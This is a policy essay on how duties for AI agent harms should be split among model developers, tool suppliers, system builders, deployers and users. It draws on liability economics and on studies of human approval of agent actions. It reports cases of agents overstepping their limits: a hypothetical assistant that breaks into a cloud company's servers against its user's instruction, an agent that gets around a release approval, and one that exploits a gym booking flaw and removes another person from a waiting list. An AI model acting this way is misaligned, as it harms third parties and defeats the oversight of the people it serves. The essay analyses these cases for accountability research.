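Economists ask which assignment of duties has the lowest total cost to everyone. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In his view, the main aim of accident law, besides justice, is to minimise the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. By this standard, an agent that never made a wrong refund decision would be too expensive if preventing the last few mistakes cost more than the mistakes themselves.

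Calabresi proposed putting the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no court has to work out which precautions those are. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, he restated the test so that the loss falls on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. A shop may be able to cap refunds cheaply, but it is badly placed to make that comparison if the software firm has never told it how often the agent misreads dates.

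*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, separates accidents where only the injurer's care affects the risk, such as a plane falling on a house, from those where the victim's care matters too, such as a collision between a car and a bicycle. If the driver always pays for all the damage, the cyclist has less financial reason to fit lights. Shavell wrote about injurers and victims, but the same reasoning applies to two firms whose precautions both affect a customer.

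An example with invented figures shows why this matters for agents. A developer's model runs in 10,000 deployments, each with an expected harm of £2,000 a year, or £20 million in all. The developer can halve the harm by fixing a weakness in the model, at a cost of £1 million a year. Each deployer can also restrict its agent's permissions, at a cost of £300 a year in extra staff time. If every deployer does so, the total cost is £3 million a year, and whatever harm is left is halved.

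| Who takes care (invented figures) | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £20 million | £20 million |
| Developer alone | £1 million | £10 million | £11 million |
| Deployers alone | £3 million | £10 million | £13 million |
| Both | £4 million | £5 million | £9 million |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, since it can prevent £10 million of harm for a third of what the deployers would spend. But giving the duty to the developer alone costs £2 million a year more than giving a duty to each side, because a typical deployer still expects £1,000 of harm after the fix, and the permission limits would prevent £500 of that for £300.

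Making one side pay for all the harm would not produce the best result either, unless the two sides could bargain easily. If the developer pays for all the harm, it makes the fix, because spending £1 million saves it £10 million. The deployers then have no financial reason to restrict their agents, and the total cost is £11 million. The developer could require those limits in its terms of use, but it would struggle to check that 10,000 shops complied.

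If each of 10,000 deployers pays for the harm its own agent causes, each will spend £300 on restricting the agent, because this saves it £1,000. No single deployer will spend £1 million on a fix that saves it another £500, so the restrictions and the remaining harm cost £13 million in total. The deployers could in theory pay the developer £100 each for the fix, but somebody would have to bring them all together, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. A developer could avoid this problem by charging more for a safer model, provided that deployers could tell it from an unsafe one.

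Giving duties to both parties can cost more than giving one to the developer alone. If the developer's fix removed 80% of the harm instead of half, each deployer would be left with £400 of harm, and spending £300 on the limits would prevent only £200 of it. The total cost would be £5 million with the fix alone and £6 million with both the fix and the limits. With these figures, the limits cost more than they save once the fix removes more than 70% of the harm.

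The average also hides differences between deployers. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 agents can make large payments and cause £8,000 of harm each, while the other 8,000 cause £500 each. The total is still £20 million. After the fix, permission limits prevent £2,000 of harm in each risky deployment but only £125 in each of the others, which is less than the £300 they cost. If only the risky 2,000 restrict their agents, care costs £1.6 million and the remaining harm is £6 million. The total falls to £7.6 million, which is lower than under any arrangement in the table.

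Developers often don't know which deployments are risky. Parties further down the chain know more about how the agent is used but, as IMDA's working group observes, have less opportunity to change its basic behaviour. This is a strong economic reason to give each side separate duties, because neither could do the other's work well even if it were willing to pay for it.

Calabresi's idea still holds despite these objections if we apply it to each precaution separately, rather than looking only for the one firm that can take precautions most cheaply overall. For example, the developer can fix the model most cheaply, while a shop can most cheaply cap its own refunds.

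### Where fairness and cost part company

The moral and economic grounds often assign a duty to the same party. The party most able to prevent a harm can often do so at the lowest cost, and Goodin, a utilitarian, would assign duties largely by their consequences anyway. The grounds conflict most clearly when the victim is the one who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a customer could avoid most wrongful refusals by photographing every receipt and packing slip, and a minute of her time costs less than any check the shop could run. A calculation of total cost could give her the duty. But she did not choose the agent and earns nothing from it, and the shop would be saving money by making her do its paperwork. It is reasonable to ask her to keep a receipt, but not to collect evidence against the agent, even if doing so costs little.

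The sums also count each pound the same, whoever loses it. The courier may miss his rent over an amount that the developer would not notice. Miller takes this kind of difference into account in his own proposal for climate change. He would spare countries where poverty is widespread and divide the burden among the rest so that each gives up the same amount of economic growth per person. Applied to a value chain, his idea would favour giving a two-person shop some help with its £300, even though the total in the table is the same whoever pays.

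Bargaining power is a third influence on who bears a duty, but neither fairness nor efficiency supports it. A party's bargaining power does not determine whether it is the cheapest cost avoider. IMDA's group warns that leaving the division to the market could load most of the risk onto consumers and others who are in a weak position to negotiate.

The hardest conflict arises when the party best able to prevent a harm gained least from the agent. For example, a volunteer might maintain a free program that connects agents to order databases and is used by a hundred software firms. Two days of testing a year, worth about £1,000, would prevent £200,000 of wrong refund decisions. She is by far the cheapest cost avoider, and she would also have the duty if it were assigned by capacity. But she has earned nothing from the program and made no promises about it, and the firms that use it could have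 paid for a supported one.

It would be unfair to make the volunteer test the program for free and wasteful to excuse everybody. Separating the duty to do the work from the duty to pay for it avoids both problems. The software firms, which profit from the program, should pay for the testing, and the volunteer or someone equally skilled should do it. If she declines, the duty passes to the firms that chose to rely on her. If each firm then tested the program alone, they would spend £100,000 in total on protection that costs £1,000 when they share it.

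## What can each party in the chain control?

A party can take a precaution only if it has some control over what goes wrong. Some forms of control in an agent's value chain are much stronger than others. If the payment service rejects every refund above £50, the refund agent cannot pay out £60, whatever the customer writes. An instruction from the software firm never to exceed £50 is weaker, because the model may not follow it.

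Six cyber security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may bypass their standing instructions to reach a goal. They add that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one example, a company lets an agent that installs security updates write to any file on the company's computers. An employee from outside the IT group asks the agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

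### From training to the customer's message

The model developer chooses the training data and method, tests the model for safety, and can build in safeguards against harmful output. It could, for example, train the model to report that it cannot find a returns policy instead of inventing one. If other firms reach the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can also cut off their access, as the working annex to IMDA's paper points out. But the developer does not know what those firms will do with the model, and has not tested it with the memory, tools and outside systems of a particular agent.

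A tool supplier controls how its tool works and how secure it is. The payment service could refuse to refund the same order twice, but it cannot tell why the agent is requesting a refund, because a refund for a broken kettle looks the same as one a customer obtained by lying.

The system builder chooses the model and tools, writes the standing instructions, and decides where the agent must wait for human approval. Because it puts the parts together, it is also the first party that can test the whole agent. According to *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software industry trade body BSA, firms that build a model into a product know what they changed, but usually cannot directly see how the model was originally developed or how customers use the product. Reed and colleagues write that these firms are often smaller and less technically capable than model developers,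 although they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs.

The deployer chooses the agent's job. The shop could have the agent draft replies for an employee to send, or let it pay refunds on its own. The shop also decides which records the agent may read, change or delete, and how many staff to assign to it, though assigning staff doesn't ensure that they can supervise it. A shop that bought a finished product probably can't see a flaw in its design. If the payment service fails, the shop can only stop using the agent or process refunds another way.

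An end user controls the task, the information she supplies, and any approvals the agent asks her for. This gives the owner of a personal assistant a lot of influence, but the kettle customer writes one message and approves nothing. The courier has no control and can only contest the complaint afterwards.

Some controls are beyond any single firm once agents from different organisations deal with one another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum level of governance between the agents. The Gradient Institute, which employs them, says in its summary that with each tier the controls move further beyond the deployer's reach, towards shared frameworks and public infrastructure. The department says the report also identifies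 gaps where nobody can currently act.

### Alice's assistant

IMDA's working group tried out this division of control on a hypothetical case. Company Y sells a personal assistant agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing, as a person would. Alice gives it access to an online document, hosted by cloud company Z, with her name, phone number and card details, including a payment limit. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight.

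At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant cannot open the document. To get the details, the assistant breaks into Z's servers, even though Z has taken the security measures standard in its industry. The break-in causes further downtime and makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the assistant described the break-in as a high-impact action that it would normally have consulted Alice about. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

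The group then considered what each party could reasonably have done within its own area of control.

| Party | Measures the group considered |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow users' instructions; build in safeguards against illegal or harmful actions; disclose the gaps in both |
| Tool supplier | The browser tool worked correctly, so perhaps only extra safeguards, such as blocking websites known to be harmful |
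| Company Y (system builder) | Test whether the agent follows instructions and avoids unsafe actions; add safeguards if it does badly; give users ways to oversee it; disclose remaining risks |
| Alice (end user) | Tell the agent to ask before sensitive or high-impact actions; monitor it as it works |
| Cloud company Z | Standard security, which it had; perhaps specific defences against agents |
| Owners of the exposed documents | None, beyond choosing where to keep their documents |

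For Alice, the group suggested the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had already given the kind of instruction the group had in mind. Members were less sure about monitoring, because a general-purpose agent may do something unexpected at any point and watching it constantly is a large burden. If a user has to stay up until midnight to watch an agent book a class, delegating the task saves her little effort.

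Better wording might not have helped her either. If the written reasoning is accurate, the assistant understood her instruction and disregarded it. The group treated this evidence cautiously because a model's written reasoning does not always accurately show what led to its actions.

The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. Agents act in unforeseeable ways, and safeguards still have limits, especially for general-purpose agents. That left open who should bear the loss. Some members saw advantages in strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

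But this conclusion depends on how much care is reasonable. A list of approved websites might not have stopped the break-in, because Alice had authorised the assistant to use Z's service. Y might have stopped it by using ordinary code, rather than the model, to block everything except opening that one document until Alice approved. But the class might then have filled up while she slept. Y would have been selling a safer but less useful assistant, so some of the harm that looks unavoidable results from making the product more useful.

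Some members said that an agent's degree of autonomy can be a design choice, such as the choice to give it a web browser. An approval step offers little more protection than an instruction if the agent can bypass it. The group heard about a real agent that had fixed a fault in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval.

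A similar incident occurred in Australia three months after IMDA's paper. In *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, Sharma (2026) reports that a man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which Andrew had not asked it to do.

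The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person review what they do. It also advised firms that run or develop online services to look for weaknesses in their software. It gave no specific advice to model developers. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, so the first piece of advice would have given Andrew no reason to avoid using an agent. The errand was risky because of the agent's access and its readiness to exploit a flaw, and the model's developer has a good deal of influence over that readiness.

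### The case for placing most duties upstream

In both cases, the agent was willing to interfere with someone else's system to finish a trivial task. The model developer can train a model not to do this, while everyone further down the chain can only instruct or restrain the model they receive. This is the main reason to place most duties on the developer.

Scale is another reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies that host closed models, whose inner workings they keep private, can roll out a fix to all users. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that developers can address some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, more reliably than every firm that builds agents could by adding overlapping safeguards. The many shops that use an agent cannot retrain its model, and most would not know that it needed retraining. NTIA, a US government agency,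 adds in the report section *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers have privileged knowledge, but it also found good reasons to hold deployers accountable.

Self-driving cars offer a precedent. According to a policy brief by the think tank interface, the law increasingly shifts responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and software developers as cars take over more of the driving, because a person with no effective control over a vehicle should not be at fault for how it drives. Alice is more like a passenger than a driver when her assistant works while she sleeps.

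Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, takes a moderate form of this position in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). She thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but firms hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. Some of IMDA's members also stressed that developers have the most control over their models. At the earlier Singapore roundtable, Norhashim recorded the view that developers are often best placed to make systemic changes after systemic failures.

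Deployers have a commercial stake in how the duties are divided, though Lior has no obvious one. Regulators hold banks directly liable for failures and biases in their AI systems, so at the time of the roundtable banks were negotiating special terms with developers. The more duties developers have, the fewer a bank has to perform or pay for.

The upstream position is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the same behaviour can be a fault in one deployment and the purpose of another. A security company may use an agent to break into its clients' systems, with their permission, and report the weak points. If the developer trained the model never to do this, Alice's cloud company would be safer, but the security company would lose a useful tool. The developer often can't tell which of the two it is serving. A car manufacturer has much less of this problem, since it knows people will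 drive its cars on roads.

### The case for placing most duties downstream

A model can pay a refund or delete a file only if somebody connects it to a bank account or a file system and decides what it may do there. A model that often misreads dates is a nuisance if an employee checks its drafts, but it does harm if a shop lets it refuse refunds by itself. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its comments to NTIA that regulators should concentrate on the organisations that put AI to use, because their choices matter most for how the technology affects society.

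Deployers also find out first when something goes wrong. BSA calls the deployer "generally best positioned" to know how people use the system and whether this fits its intended use. The deployer can also arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. BSA still wants developers to have some duties. It argues that responsibilities should fit a company's role, which prevents unworkable obligations for things outside its control. This is sensible, but it also suits the trade body's members that sell software, because duties concerning a product's use then fall mainly on their customers.

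Some members of IMDA's group also wanted to limit model developers' legal duties to safeguards and testing for general risks, such as invented facts, bias and data leaks, because developers cannot anticipate every use. The group included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as from DBS Bank, a deployer. The paper does not attribute views to individual members or present them as their employers' positions. Google's charitable arm paid for the earlier roundtable, which is relevant to its arguments for limiting developers' liability, although the report also gives arguments against doing so.

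One of those arguments compares developers to universities, which educate students but are not responsible for what they do after graduating. The comparison fails because an AI agent has no duties of its own, so it cannot take over responsibility from its developer as a graduate does from a university.

A more useful comparison from the roundtable is between suppliers of raw materials and manufacturers of components. Component manufacturers bear more responsibility because their design choices affect how the finished product works. A model is like a component because its training largely determines how persuadable or persistent an agent is.

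*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) makes the most thorough downstream argument. It rests on Promise Theory, which Burgess first developed to describe software that manages computers. The theory's central rule is that no independent party can make promises on behalf of another. Burgess compares a service to a thrown ball. The thrower cannot make the catcher catch it, so the choice lies with the catcher.

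In the same way, a model's output is only a recommendation that the agent's software does not have to follow. Whoever integrates the model is responsible for acting on its replies, however inappropriate, and the agent's owner has the "ultimate responsibility". Burgess wrote the paper outside any commercial engagement, but he has an intellectual stake in a theory he helped create.

Burgess is right that each party can refuse what it receives from the previous one, and that a firm should not pass on a model's output unchecked. But being free to refuse is of little use to someone who cannot tell that something is wrong. The shop could reject any of the agent's decisions, but it has no reason to reject one based on a date that looks normal. The principle also doesn't help people who never accepted anything, such as the owners of the documents on Z's servers. Burgess accepts that others may also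 be responsible. He would ask whether programmers had promised reasonable safeguards and kept that promise, and he thinks evidence of negligence could shift the blame.

### Duty follows control

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different precautions. Only the developer can retrain the model, and the deployer chooses the job. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts somebody. IMDA's group reached a similar view but added two factors, access to information and closeness to end users.

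The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, applies this idea in detail and would make exactly one party accountable for each component. In its example, an attacker tricks a customer service chatbot into revealing personal data from a database. The model provider is accountable for how easily such an attack can trick the model and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for containing the damage, and the application's developer for keeping the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data properly and defining what the chatbot could access.

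This keeps several parties from each relying on the others to check the same thing. But some failures don't come from any single component. Alice's assistant had a working browser, a sensible instruction, and a model with a strong tendency to complete tasks. Someone also has to be accountable for how the parts behave together, and this should usually be the system builder, since it can test them together before anyone else.

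A more serious difficulty is that firms can choose how much control to have, just as they can choose their capacity. Suppose one shop has an employee approve every refund over £50, while its competitor lets the agent pay refunds by itself. If each shop's duties depended only on the control it had when a wrong payment went out, the first shop could reduce its duties by dropping the approval step. A software firm could do the same by leaving out an off switch, and a developer by not monitoring how customers use its model.

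Economic reasoning suggests the same danger. Parties that face no risk of loss tend to spend too little on prevention, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also notes, and a party could easily escape that risk by giving up control.

The answer is to consider what each party controlled earlier. The competitor did not control the individual payment, but it did control whether payments would need approval. Control, like capacity, should therefore include what a firm could reasonably have kept. Some of IMDA's members argued similarly that, because people already know agents behave unpredictably, anyone who gives an agent more autonomy may be accepting the risk that comes with it.

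It also matters whether anyone else can take over the control that a party gives up. If a developer lets the software firm decide which requests the model refuses, the duty to choose sensibly can pass to that firm, provided it has the necessary skill and information. But as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) puts it, recording a firm further down the chain as the owner of a system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

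Sometimes a party gives up control that no one else can take over. The duty then cannot pass to anyone, and that party should make up for the lost control with other precautions while it still can.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest test of this approach. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Some developers publish them, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while hosting a model itself, including monitoring its use, revoking access, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model. The developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy.

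*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares developers' control over hosted and open-weight models. When outside evaluators found that a hosted model was flattering users excessively and encouraging self-harm, its developer could reverse the release. OpenAI could not reverse the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from a single website. People have also adapted thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards.

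Licence terms offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. Websites that host models can remove them, which deters many casual users with bad intentions but does not affect copies people already have.

Suppose the software firm behind the refund agent downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The firm gains some control, because it can adapt the model further and decide when to change versions. With a hosted model, the developer could replace the version overnight and change how the agent treats customers. The firm now has the means to test the model before each change and monitor its use, so those duties can pass to it.

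If the developer later discovers that customers can too easily persuade the model by pretending to be lawyers, it cannot correct the firm's copy, but it can publish a better version and warn people. Buytaert describes how Drupal handles security flaws this way. Its security team keeps a reported flaw private while volunteers and others prepare a fix, then publishes the fix with a warning to website owners to upgrade. The Drupal project is responsible for how it handles the flaw, but not for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with its code.

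Ordinary software updates are a good example of how to divide the duty to correct. The developer has to publish the fix and the warning, while the software firm has to watch for warnings and install the new version. This division works less well for AI models, because a firm that has adapted its copy may need to repeat that work with the new version. And people who removed the safeguards on purpose will not install anything that restores them.

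Nobody else can take over the developer's power to recall the model or monitor all its copies, and the substitutes are weak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions hidden marks in a model or its output that help trace copies, but these are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Developers can also study how people misuse similar hosted models, watch the adapted versions that others publish, and share warnings. These methods can reveal some kinds of misuse, but not what happens on private computers.

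Most of the developer's duty therefore has to come before release. Suppose a developer spends £1 million a year on monitoring that prevents £4 million of harm from its hosted model. If its duties simply ended on publication, it would save £1 million by publishing the weights, and other people would suffer the £4 million of harm. A developer that plans to publish should have to test how the model behaves after somebody removes its safeguards, a test that matters much less for a model it keeps on its own servers. It can also release the model in stages, first letting researchers use it without access to the weights, so it can still withdraw the model if they find something serious.

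People disagree about how far this duty should go. Buytaert, who describes himself as firmly in the open-weights camp, accepts that a release may be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. But he would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Blocking might not do so if people could get a similar model from another country.

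Banning open weights to prevent wrong refunds and gym bookings would be excessive. Open weights let firms keep customers' data on their own computers, let outsiders examine a model, and make everyone less dependent on a few large companies. Duties before release should also depend on who publishes the model. It is reasonable to expect months of testing from a company that spent heavily on training a model, but not from a student who publishes a small one. European product liability law makes a somewhat similar distinction. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but covers open-weight models in commercial products.

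Some people who download a model will have little technical skill. Someone who installs agent software at home and connects an open-weight model to his email is, in effect, both system builder and end user. A strict downstream rule would give him nearly all the duties, including tests he doesn't know how to run. The agent software's publishers can do much more to protect him by releasing it with narrow permissions that he has to widen himself. According to IMDA, OpenClaw came with broad access to the user's device by default.

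## Can the deployer or user really supervise the agent?

Most duties of deployers and end users depend on the last human in the chain being able to notice and prevent an agent's mistakes. Suppose the refund agent decides 600 requests a day, and the shop gives one employee two hours to check them. She needs about four minutes to compare a customer's message with the order and the returns policy, so she can either check 30 decisions properly or skim all 600 at 12 seconds each.

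The shop's procedures may name the employee as the person responsible for the agent, but nobody could do that job in two hours. A duty to supervise binds only someone who is able to fulfil it. The employee needs to know how the agent tends to fail, and she needs time to look for those failures, authority to overrule the agent, a screen that shows what it is doing, and a control that stops it.

When one of these is missing, the duty goes back to whoever could have supplied what was missing. The shop is responsible if the employee lacked time or authority, and the software firm is responsible if there was no stop control. If the model developer kept quiet about the model's tendency to misread dates, it can't blame the employee for failing to look for wrong dates.

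### The person nearest the machine

When an automated system fails, people often blame the human operator, even if she had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame for its failure.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off backup pumps, because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument directly showed them the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had the authority and the switches to intervene, but the control room's readings were misleading.

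Elish opens with a more recent death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat at the wheel to monitor the software and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The software was designed not to use emergency braking to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, and the operator was expected to do that instead. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit.

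Arizona prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact, and it gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut back to a single operator per car less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate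 safety division or formal safety plan.

The case fits Elish's description only in part, because the operator had real control over the car. But Uber's decisions had made a lapse like hers more likely and more dangerous, and the criminal courts dealt only with her lapse. An employee can deserve blame for neglecting her duty even when her employer also deserves blame for giving her a job that people predictably do badly.

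### How carefully people approve an agent's actions

Many agents stop and ask for permission before they act, which puts their users in a position similar to the operator's. Most of the evidence comes from programmers using coding agents, which write and run software. Programmers should be better than most people at supervising them, since they understand the commands and can test the results.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which reviews each action before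 the agent takes it, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, so adding a human reviewer to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about sixteen.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this comparison, because it published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. The testers also had little to lose, since the project was not theirs, and people probably take more care with their own files. Low stakes less easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were equally low throughout, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

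Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably for safe commands, which a careful user would approve too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. They may just dislike the approach, but they are evidently reading the plans.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how closely they look at seven types of action before approving them. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that could easily be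 chance.

Knowing about the danger did not help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers working on safety-critical systems were also less careful than others with six of the seven types. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

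Badly designed approval prompts are one reason user supervision fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had standing permission to act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command rather than its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

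The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing such information because they were short of time, tired or had too much to review. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit rather than trust. If a software firm's records show that a shop approved a thousand refunds, the firm can't assume that anyone at the shop considered each one.

### What changes with experience

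Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise with experience from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. These figures date from before the automated check became the default, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings.

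Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to be about getting the task done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, in a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky command.

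This matters for people outside the chain. An experienced user quickly notices when an agent isn't doing what she wants, but she has much less reason to notice when it does what she wants at someone else's expense. The man whose agent booked him a gym class got what he wanted, while another customer lost a place on the waiting list.

People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among business customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because its method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Supervision is unlikely to improve as agents take on longer tasks, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

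### What supervisors need from the rest of the chain

Even an attentive supervisor depends on others for information and controls. The shop's employee needs to know the agent's common failures, such as misreading dates on scanned receipts. She needs test results for the whole agent, because a model that does well alone may do badly with a particular database. She also needs a log that shows which date the agent used and why it refused, and controls for approving and stopping its actions. She needs notice before the model or a tool changes, because an update can invalidate earlier tests.

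Little safety information about general-purpose agents is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, using public information and correspondence with the developers. It found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety.

| What a supervisor needs | What the index found for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Results of safety tests | 25 disclosed no internal results; 23 had no information on outside testing |
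| Tests of the whole agent, not just its model | 4 had a safety report specific to the agent |
| A readable record of actions | 10 gave detailed traces; 6 gave only summarised reasoning |
| Monitoring of use | 12 offered none, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit |
| A way to stop the agent | 20 documented one; 4 had none documented despite acting autonomously |

On some business platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop them all or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop using such a platform may hesitate to act at the first sign that one agent is wrongly refusing requests, because it would also lose the agent that answers delivery questions.

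The index records what developers publish, so a blank entry doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, and a business customer may learn more under its contract. Some of the products have certainly changed since. But a small shop choosing an agent has to rely largely on public information. For platforms sold to businesses, 66% of the safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat assistants. The customers who most need to supervise an agent on other people's behalf therefore had the least public information about its safety.

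*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends ways to pass on such information. The paper covers systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. A refund agent probably isn't one, but the paper's main proposals would also suit the refund chain.

Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts, from the model developer to the software firm and from the software firm to its customer, because a customer can't make an agreement with a supplier it doesn't know about. Suppliers should volunteer information the customer wouldn't know to ask for, such as news of an update or a newly discovered risk. Customers should request the rest when they need it, for instance while investigating an incident. The more a component affects the risks of the finished system, the more a customer may reasonably ask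 about it.

Schnurr also proposes sharing information in different ways depending on how sensitive it is. Suppliers can publish a component's purpose and main functions, and share performance figures under a confidentiality agreement. The most sensitive material, such as unfixed security weaknesses, could go to a regulator or a trusted third party, who would check it without passing it on. He wants the EU's AI Office to publish guidance and model contract terms that state what suppliers should share for each legal requirement.

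Following the contracts is practical, but information can be lost at every link in the chain. The claims agent left the 55% out of its message about the courier's parcel, and companies can also weaken warnings by leaving out figures. A developer's notice that its model misreads 3% of scanned dates could reach the shop as "performance may vary". The software firm should therefore pass on warnings of known failures in their original wording, along with its own explanation.

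The proposal also has gaps. Schnurr would give these duties only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, so that rules for risky uses don't spread across the whole digital economy. This would leave out an online service that an agent finds and calls while running. CERRE's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping suppliers' duties narrow, although they aren't responsible for the paper. Schnurr leaves human oversight for later work, so he doesn't list what a person in the shop employee's position should receive.

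### What has to travel back up

Model developers know little about what happens to their models' output. Anthropic has no reliable way to link a business customer's separate requests into a single session of work. When its model orders a financial trade, the company can't tell whether the trade is real or part of a test, or whether a person will review it first. It is even less likely to discover that a shop's agent is refusing valid claims, unless somebody tells it.

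Schnurr therefore wants incident reports to go up the chain as well as down, including reports of incidents in other products that use the same component. If one shop tells the software firm about the wrong dates, the firm can protect all its other customers.

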